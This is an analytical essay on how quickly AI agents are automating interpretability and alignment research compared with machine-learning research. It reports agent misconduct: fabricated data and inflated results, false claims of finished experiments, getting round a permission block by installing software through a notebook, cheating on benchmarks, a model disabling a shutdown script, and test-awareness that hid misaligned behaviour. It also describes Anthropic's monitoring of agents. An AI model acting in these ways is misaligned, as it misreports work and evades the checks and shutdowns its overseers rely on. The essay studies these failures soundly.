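Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The 13-point gain is about twice its standard error by a rough calculation, so it is probably real. However, Claude produced both the proposals and the verdicts.

Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, Claude's proposals won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview did equally well on those moments, it would win about 42% of the time on an equal mix of good and bad moments.

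### Success rates on everyday work

Anthropic tracks how often Claude Code, its coding agent, succeeds in real sessions with staff. A Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

OpenAI's records show a slower rise on research tasks that take two to four hours, an estimated 23 points between March and October 2026. Naam argues that OpenAI's agents are falling behind forecasts based on METR's chart, a useful warning against applying benchmark trends to real work.

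Success rates on everyday work are hard to compare over time because people change which tasks they give to agents. If they hand over more difficult tasks as the models get better, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models improve, or even fall. If they learn which tasks to avoid, it will rise even if the models stay the same. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, only partly solves this, because some three-hour tasks are much harder than others. The two companies' figures also can't show whether Claude is improving faster than OpenAI's models, because the companies measure different tasks in different ways.

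### An indirect clue from computing power

One of Anthropic's figures separates safety research, which includes interpretability, from other work. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety research used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D, but about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven AI R&D.

If the AI-driven work is part of the total, these two percentages show how AI-driven each kind of research was. Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 units of computing power that week, and 250 of them went to AI-driven work. (The 250 is invented.)

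| | Safety research | Other AI R&D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven | 30 | 220 | 250 |
| Not AI-driven | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| AI-driven share | 50% | 23% | 25% |

The AI-driven share of computing power was about 2.1 times as high in safety research as in the rest. The invented number doesn't affect this result. In general, if AI-driven work uses a share d of the total, the ratio is

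(0.12 × d / 0.06) / (0.88 × d / 0.94) = 2.1

and d cancels out. Since Anthropic's percentages are approximate, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.5 if both are rounded to the nearest whole number.

Taken at face value, this is evidence that safety research does not lag behind in automation. But safety research includes other work besides interpretability, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. If interpretability used 6 of the 60 units in the example, a reader could not tell from the totals whether AI drove all 6 or none.

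Computing power is also a poor measure of labour. A person can spend an hour starting a large training run that then uses a huge amount of computing power for weeks. If Anthropic's total includes such runs, they could make other AI R&D look less AI-driven even though people did little of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. The figures don't count that expertise, so AI could drive half of the computing power used for safety research and still do much less than half of the work. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital, which would help show how much still goes to people.

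The calculation also covers only one week, so it can't show whether safety research is being automated faster or more slowly than other research. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would show whether the ratio is changing.

### Research agents at Goodfire

For interpretability, the best records are first-hand accounts from researchers. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of work with an interpretability agent called Scribe. Scribe runs experiments in a Jupyter notebook, which keeps code, results and notes in one file. A large model stays loaded in the notebook between steps, so the agent can fix a small mistake without starting over.

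Goodfire describes four experiments that Scribe carried out:

- finding features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA
- finding a direction in an image model's weights that could be removed to reduce unwanted memorisation
- steering an image generator with the difference between its activations for smiling and frowning faces
- locating the neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi

In the Evo 2 experiment, the researchers gave Scribe example code, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it for "interesting SAE features" related to known biology. Scribe found a feature for ribosomal RNA that researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported in the Evo 2 paper. The match is a good sign, although the training data for Scribe's underlying language model might have included the paper.

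These examples show that agents could carry out whole interpretability experiments in 2025, but not how often they succeeded, because Goodfire picked them as illustrations and doesn't report how many other experiments failed. Its researchers still chose the questions, and in the steering experiment they also supplied a short description of the method.

Goodfire found agents particularly useful for trying several approaches at once. Two research agents can investigate the same question separately and replicate each other's results, whereas two software agents writing the same feature may get in each other's way. Agents also often proposed good follow-up experiments after a successful first one. Their broad knowledge helps too. For example, an agent can identify the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA as marking where a protein ends, which an AI specialist might not recognise.

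### How the agents failed

Goodfire's agents tended to be too optimistic about their results. When a bug prevented one kind of experiment from finishing, an agent might generate artificial data and plot the trend it expected to see. Some agents presented failures as successes, for example by calling an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal" or by emphasising the one input in a hundred that worked. Others accepted an accuracy of 100% without suspecting a bug.

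Goodfire's explanation is that research has no equivalent of the unit tests a software agent can run to check whether its code works. An agent has to judge when an experiment is finished and when a result is too good to be true. Researchers learn to make these judgments from experience that is hard to put into instructions.

Agents also lacked much of the context people had. A researcher on a project remembers which ideas the team has already tried, or can find an old discussion in Slack. An agent starts without this knowledge unless someone writes it down. Goodfire considers the lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation that even the best instruction file can't fix.

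Security was another problem. When a permission block stopped some agents from installing software, they noticed that they could run the install command through the notebook instead. Teams that give agents this tool therefore have to build extra safeguards.

### What supervision costs

Goodfire says human verification is the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents. Its researchers spend more of their time planning, writing out their reasoning, and reviewing what agents produce. To reduce the reviewing, they have other models criticise an experiment during or after the run. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

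Goodfire doesn't report how many hours its researchers spend on reviews. As a rough guide, human experts in the MechEvalAgent study took an average of 2.2 hours to check an interpretability project. At that rate, ten agents that each finish a project overnight would create 22 hours of review, or almost three working days for one person. Adding more agents wouldn't produce more verified results unless the team also added reviewers or automated part of the review.

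*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about MechEvalAgent, argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation. It describes agents that claimed to have switched off parts of a network to test a hypothesis, though their code hadn't done so. But researchers don't yet have good tools for checking the agents that do the evaluation.

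According to Goodfire, unchecked results do less damage in research than in software. Engineers who don't understand code that agents wrote may struggle to build on it without using more agents. Waiting to review an agent's experiment limits how much researchers can learn from agents, but they can usually continue with related questions in the meantime.

Anthropic uses automated monitoring to try to catch dangerous behaviour by its AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and software checked every action before it took effect. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. This monitoring doesn't replace a researcher who checks whether an agent's conclusions are correct.

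### Comparing the accounts with controlled tests

Practitioners' accounts can be biased, since people are more likely to publish impressive results and may want to promote their tools. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and says it hopes agents will advance the field. Its account is most convincing where it describes failures, some of which later tests also found. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents also did the engineering well but showed poor judgment about which approaches to pursue.

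In the shadow evaluations, when an AI referee raised sound objections, the agents mostly narrowed their claims rather than improving the research. An AI critic can therefore save reviewers time by finding errors without making the project much better.

Some evidence suggests that agents are becoming more honest. Goodfire expected many of the agents' bad habits to disappear as models became more capable. In mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had misrepresented experiments to get a better result. This comparison involves only two agents, with different tasks and harnesses, so it can't show how quickly such failures are becoming less common.

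Goodfire has also released a set of interpretability tasks that could help measure this. The tasks come from several papers and include finding circuits and analysing linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's activations). Goodfire hasn't audited them thoroughly enough to call them a formal benchmark, and some agents lose points because they format their answers incorrectly. But if researchers fixed the scoring and ran successive models in the same harness, they could see how much each generation improved on the kind of work Goodfire described.

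## Why the two rates might differ

Goodfire attributed many of its agents' mistakes to the lack of anything like a unit test for research. Consistent with this, agents have improved quickly on tasks that a program can score, while reviewers rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations, where the agents had no score to aim for. If automatic checks matter this much, interpretability might automate more slowly than machine-learning research because it has fewer of them. The two fields may also differ in how much of the work is routine engineering, how much experiments cost, what companies train their models to do, and how often researchers change their goals.

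METR's results for computer use showed that a lower level of automation doesn't imply a lower rate, so each cause may affect only the level or only the rate.

### The case for checking interpretability automatically

In 2025, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued that interpretability is easier to automate than much other safety research because software can verify its progress. The contributor counted a method as interpretability if it used a model's internals to outperform methods limited to inputs and outputs. Researchers can then score a method by how much it helps with practical tasks, which avoids the problem of scoring explanations.

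The proposed procedure has four steps:

1. A research agent develops an interpretability method, using a set of practice tasks.
2. The agent applies the method once to the model under study and stores the result, much as researchers train a sparse autoencoder once and then reuse it.
3. A second agent attempts new tasks, which the research agent has never seen, with and without the stored result.
4. The research agent earns a reward if the stored result improves the second agent's performance or saves computing power.

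The tasks need answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, the second agent might have to predict the score a model would reach on a test with the best possible prompt. Finding that score by trial and error could take thousands of prompts, but knowledge of how the model works might let an agent find it with far fewer. The contributor thought about 25 such tasks would be enough. Interpretability would then resemble the problems in RE-Bench, where an agent has a number to improve and can use any method.

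The contributor estimated that open-ended interpretability research requires a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours, and predicted with 66% confidence that AI would automate it between 2027 and 2030. But the contributor assumed that time horizons double every 100 to 250 days, a rate taken from METR's work on software and machine-learning tasks, so the prediction can't be evidence that horizons in interpretability grow that fast.

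### Why a better score may not mean better understanding

The obvious reply is that a score for an explanation, or for a method that is supposed to explain something, is only a proxy for understanding. The contributor's own forecast partly concedes this. It considers what would happen if agents did far better than people at the proposed tasks:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A complete and readable account of the network | 5% |
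| General structures that explain most of its performance | 35% |
| A collection of separate tools that give researchers no systematic insight | 25% |
| Methods that don't rely on interpretability do better on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

By these numbers, agents would be as likely to raise the score without explaining the network as to explain much of it (40% each).

The AuditBench results suggest the same problem, since the most successful tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. An agent rewarded for finding hidden behaviours might therefore learn to ask the model better questions without ever examining its internals.

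In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes being misled by a score. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team didn't know how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

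Reconstruction error works as an automatic check because a program can calculate it exactly. An agent could have taken over the whole job of reducing it in 2024, but the team would still have known little about what sparse autoencoders were good for.

Practical tasks are better proxies, but agents can exploit them too. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a test full of explicit admissions but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post criticising the team's approach, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and a metric end up working only on the metric.

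The team responds that some tasks measure understanding directly. Researchers can hide a goal in a model and ask colleagues to find it. They can also use an explanation to predict what an intervention will do, then run the intervention. A program can score many such predictions, so interpretability has more automatic checks than its critics sometimes suggest. But a correct prediction confirms only part of an explanation. In the Dallas example, switching the state to California changed the answer to Sacramento, which supports the claim that the model represents the state but doesn't show that the explanation is complete.

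The lack of checks probably lowers the level of automation in interpretability, especially for explaining results. It could also lower the rate, because AI developers find it harder to train a model on work they can't score. The best evidence that it doesn't affect the rate is METR's finding that AI models improved by similar amounts on messy and clean tasks, though none of those tasks was as messy as real research. The evidence would be stronger if people graded explanations from a series of models against known circuits, and the grades improved as quickly as the models' scores on software tasks.

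### A safety problem with a score

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are a useful test of this explanation because they worked on safety problems whose results can be scored. If agents do well on such problems, the subject of safety isn't itself an obstacle to automation. Neither of the experiments below is interpretability research, so they test how much automatic checks matter, not how well agents explain networks.

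*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the April 2026 experiment on weak supervision. A small language model judged which of two chat answers was better, and a larger model learned from these unreliable judgments. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for training methods that would close the gap between the small model's accuracy and the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct answers.

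The agents recovered 97% of this gap, compared with 23% for the two researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers tuned only four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited solutions to the scoring server.

The best method worked fairly well on other data, recovering 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the results on programming worse. Wen and colleagues then adapted one of the agents' better methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one method and a simple way of extracting the model's opinions, so this is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't work at scale. It does show that a result of 97% on small models is a poor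 predictor of the benefit to a large one.

One method searched the larger model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, used that direction to decide which of the teacher's judgments to trust, and recovered 93% of the gap. The agents successfully used an interpretability technique because it improved a practical score, much as one would expect from the Alignment Forum argument. But they could get that score without explaining what the direction represented or how the model used it.

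Some agents bypassed the problem. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and had the larger model choose that answer. On the programming task, another ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers disqualified these solutions.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the problem it studied "unusually well-suited to automation" and notes that alignment research often involves vaguer problems than capabilities research. The success is therefore evidence about a problem the researchers chose because results on it could be scored.

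### Ten alignment failures

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more problems. Its agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattering the user, inventing facts and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported an agent that reduced several measured failures of this kind.

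For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Training the target model with each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and an evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the target's general abilities.

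The score combined three to five benchmarks. If c is the fraction of the distance to a perfect result that a method closes on each of n benchmarks, then

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 60% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 40%, but this formula gives it zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by ignoring a benchmark. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the results didn't generalise to other tests. The same problem could arise in interpretability, where researchers often judge a description or a circuit by a single number.

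When the agents had several benchmarks, their leading methods reduced all ten failures on another benchmark they never saw. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the original targets. In most cases, they also reduced the behaviour in conversations with an automated auditor.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on a proposal. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

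This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas, because they tested about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, whereas the human researchers submitted about four ideas per failure and couldn't test or revise them. If all these ideas had come from the same pool, the best of 150 would beat the best of four about 97% of the time, and would win on all seven failures about 82% of the time. The scoring formula also puts untested ideas at a severe disadvantage, since an idea that fails to improve just one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents.

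The result does show that, with an automatic score, an agent with mediocre judgment can try many ideas and keep the ones that score well. In a further test, starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference to their results. Anthropic suggests that the volume of experiments may compensate for a lack of research taste, the ability to tell in advance which ideas are promising. Without a reliable score, people would have to pick out the good ideas themselves, and checking results is already the main bottleneck for Goodfire's researchers.

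A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became the reported method for any failure. The monitor may have missed other attempts, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

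The study was also closer to production than the April experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had used the same kind of audit to improve its data, and Anthropic acknowledges that such audits are only proxies for behaviour in real use. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

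These experiments support the view that a good score raises the level of automation, even in safety research. They don't show how fast automation is increasing, because nobody ran successive models on the same problem. Researchers could run a similar test within interpretability by repeating SAEScientist-Bench, whose agents never saw their scores. This time, the agents would have a scoring server for practice concepts and then be tested on new ones. If they did no better, missing feedback would be a poor explanation for the original agents' mistakes.

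### Research that people can't check reliably

People may not recognise good research when they see it, a harder problem that the experiments above avoid. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this problem is more common in alignment than in capabilities research.

Researchers sometimes call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically wrong.

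Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, test it and adjust the training. Alignment researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous model to see what it does, so they rely on indirect evidence, including measurements of the model's internals. They then have to judge what that evidence implies about a situation nobody has observed.

Training on human approval can make an agent's explanations look better than they are. Suppose 20% of the explanations contain an error that reviewers always notice, and another 20% contain an error they never notice. Training could remove the first kind completely. Reviewers would then see the error rate fall from 20% to zero, although a fifth of the explanations would still be wrong. The apparent rise in automation would exaggerate the real one.

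Agents may also repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose ten studies support the same conclusion and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one interpretability technique that has a 10% chance of being invalid, the chance is 10%. Goodfire found it useful to have two agents replicate each other's experiments, but two copies of one model are probably less independent than two researchers.

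In interpretability, this argument applies most strongly to claims about whether a model is safe. In much other interpretability research, people can correct their mistakes. They can intervene on a small model as often as they like, and later studies have found errors in published circuit explanations and neuron descriptions. Progress this way can be slow, but it doesn't require anyone to deploy a dangerous model.

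Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is slower but do not measure by how much. They cite evidence from current systems, including that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. People can still easily catch many errors like these. Agents might also improve the checking. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes this for several kinds of evaluation, including methods that make models more transparent.

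If checking improves as fast as the agents do, the difficulty of supervising them would lower the level of automation without slowing its growth. Researchers could test this by planting errors in interpretability reports written by successive models. If AI-assisted reviewers caught a constant or rising share of the errors, that would count against the prediction that checking becomes harder as agents improve.

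### The share of routine engineering

Agents are good at engineering in both fields, but one may involve more of it than the other. The speed-up formula from the previous section shows how much this could matter. Suppose engineering makes up 70% of the work in machine-learning research and 40% in interpretability. These shares are illustrative, since no measured figures appear to exist.

| AI makes the engineering faster by a factor of | Speed-up with 70% engineering | Speed-up with 40% engineering |
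|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

In this example, if agents make engineering ten times as fast, machine-learning research becomes 2.7 times as fast and interpretability research only 1.6 times as fast. The agents are equally good in both fields, and the rates differ because engineering is a smaller share of interpretability research.

Further speedups in engineering bring diminishing returns in both fields. As the engineering speedup rises from twofold to tenfold, machine-learning research becomes a further 76% faster and interpretability 25% faster. From tenfold to a hundredfold, the further gains are only 20% and 6%, because most of the time is then spent on work that agents haven't sped up. After that, progress depends mainly on whether agents take over other tasks. The field with more automation still benefits more from the same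 increase in its automated share. With a tenfold speedup, an increase of ten percentage points makes machine-learning research 32% faster and interpretability 16% faster.

Some machine-learning work is almost entirely automatable. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, spent months adjusting the training of a GPT-2 model by hand. An agent then took a single night to find improvements he had missed. He recommends that researchers take themselves out of the process wherever an objective metric exists. The example shows how far automation can go on a well-defined problem, but not how much of machine-learning research consists of such problems.

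Interpretability may also involve more engineering than the 40% in the example. Many of the agents that tried to explain circuits failed because of programming mistakes, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did all the engineering for two projects about the insides of models. Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes a fixed mix of tasks. When engineering takes much less time, researchers may run ten experiments instead of one and spend more time interpreting the results.

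Work diaries would better show whether the rates differ because interpretability researchers and machine-learning researchers spend different shares of their time on tasks that agents already do well. If the shares were similar, this explanation would fail. The team-by-team surveys that Anthropic showed METR might contain an early indication.

### The cost and duration of experiments

Interpretability research should be automated faster because its experiments need less compute. Patching an activation or steering with a feature only requires running a trained model, while testing a new training method requires training one. The agents that explained designed circuits spent less than $2 per circuit, but an agent working on PostTrainBench gets ten hours on a GPU.

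The length of an experiment matters because agents often succeed by trying many things. In the study of ten alignment failures, five agents tested about 150 methods in up to 48 hours. If every experiment had taken a full day, they could have tested only ten. If each method had a 2% chance of being a breakthrough, the chance of finding at least one would be 95% with 150 attempts and 18% with ten.

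Machine-learning researchers can reduce this disadvantage by testing ideas on small models first. In Fortune (2026), Karpathy predicts that AI companies will have swarms of agents tune small models and then test the best ideas at progressively larger scales. His own system only had to handle 630 lines of code, and he acknowledges that the process is much more complex at a large company. The April experiment illustrates the risk that an improvement in a small model disappears in a larger one.

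Interpretability has the same problem with scale. The Google DeepMind team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. Methods that use a model's internals were resource-intensive to apply to such a large model, so the team read the model's written reasoning and changed the prompt. This was enough to show that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

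The advantage may also shrink for the problems that matter most. Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each test slow. They expect alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Interpretability researchers trying to explain such failures would also have to wait for them to occur.

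Cheap experiments mainly raise the level of automation, because they let an agent get more done at the same ability. They would raise the rate only if costs fell faster in interpretability than in machine-learning research, or if developers used the experiments to train better agents. In the shadow evaluations, both original agents left more than half of their credit for model calls unspent, which is evidence against computing power being the main limit on open-ended research. If the same model produced much better explanations with a larger budget, that would suggest cost still matters.

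### What companies train their models to do

Training affects the rate more directly than the other causes. If every new model gets more training on machine-learning engineering and none on interpretability, the gap between the two abilities should grow unless the skills transfer.

AI companies have a strong commercial reason to automate the research that improves their models. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement about "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same computing power. The company describes them as a competitive advantage that builds on itself and expects Claude to discover them without human help.

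Interpretability has less obvious commercial value than machine-learning research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses the complaint that the field has contributed little to recent progress in AI and gives several counterexamples, including a 2013 method that helped researchers build a leading image classifier. These examples show that interpretability can improve models, but not that companies train their agents to do interpretability research.

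No company appears to have published how much of its training uses tasks from each field. The only direct comparison of two successive models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, is consistent with training having an effect, but the results are too noisy to establish that it does.

Models such as Transluce's neuron describer and the activation oracles are trained for interpretability, but they do a narrow job. An agent that runs whole investigations needs to choose experiments and recognise misleading results.

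Training on programming also helps with interpretability, since agents that write better code complete more experiments. AI developers sometimes suggest that training on more and more checkable tasks will also improve performance on other tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work where people can't judge the results. They don't consider the models' skill at writing a counterexample, because people can judge writing well enough to provide a training signal.

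A controlled experiment could separate the effect of specialized training from that of general ability. A developer could train a copy of a model further on programming and machine-learning tasks, then test both versions on designed circuits and feature discovery. If the copy improved about as much on interpretability as on machine-learning tasks, the difference in training incentives would matter little.

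### Changing goals within interpretability

Machine-learning researchers often change their methods, but they usually still want a model that performs better. Interpretability researchers also disagree about their goals. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a song that mocks interpretability's methods, says the field "is still figuring out what its true goals are". It adds that other areas of AI are in no better shape and would benefit from more self-criticism.

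In 2025, for example, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up its focus on completely reverse-engineering networks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). It now works on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with practical tasks. The team was disappointed with earlier progress. Sparse autoencoders still had large errors, and networks often compensate when a researcher switches a component off, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Newer models also behave in ways more relevant to safety, which gives researchers better problems to study.

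Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one case that influenced the team. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers solved a practical problem without knowing much about how the model worked.

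Changes in research priorities make the rate of automation hard to measure, because old benchmarks stop representing what researchers do. For example, a DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority the year before SAEScientist-Bench came out. An agent that reached expert level on the benchmark would be automating work that at least one leading team now does less of.

New goals can also slow automation itself. Agents may need different tools and examples, and their supervisors have to learn what good results look like. But the shift towards practical tasks could instead speed up automation, since it gives agents more scores to improve. The DeepMind team recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning, and current agents can do both. The team's change of direction might therefore make interpretability research more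 automated even if AI doesn't improve.

The field has moved in more than one direction. The DeepMind team accepts that curiosity-driven research may occasionally produce larger breakthroughs, and it calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several. Cammarata's return to single neurons in 2026 is closer to that older ambition.

Giving every new model the same set of old tasks would separate changing goals from slow automation. If agents improved as quickly on a fixed set of interpretability tasks as on machine-learning tasks, changing goals, rather than slower growth in ability, would explain why progress looks uneven. If they improved more slowly even on the fixed set, something other than changing goals would have to be slowing them down.
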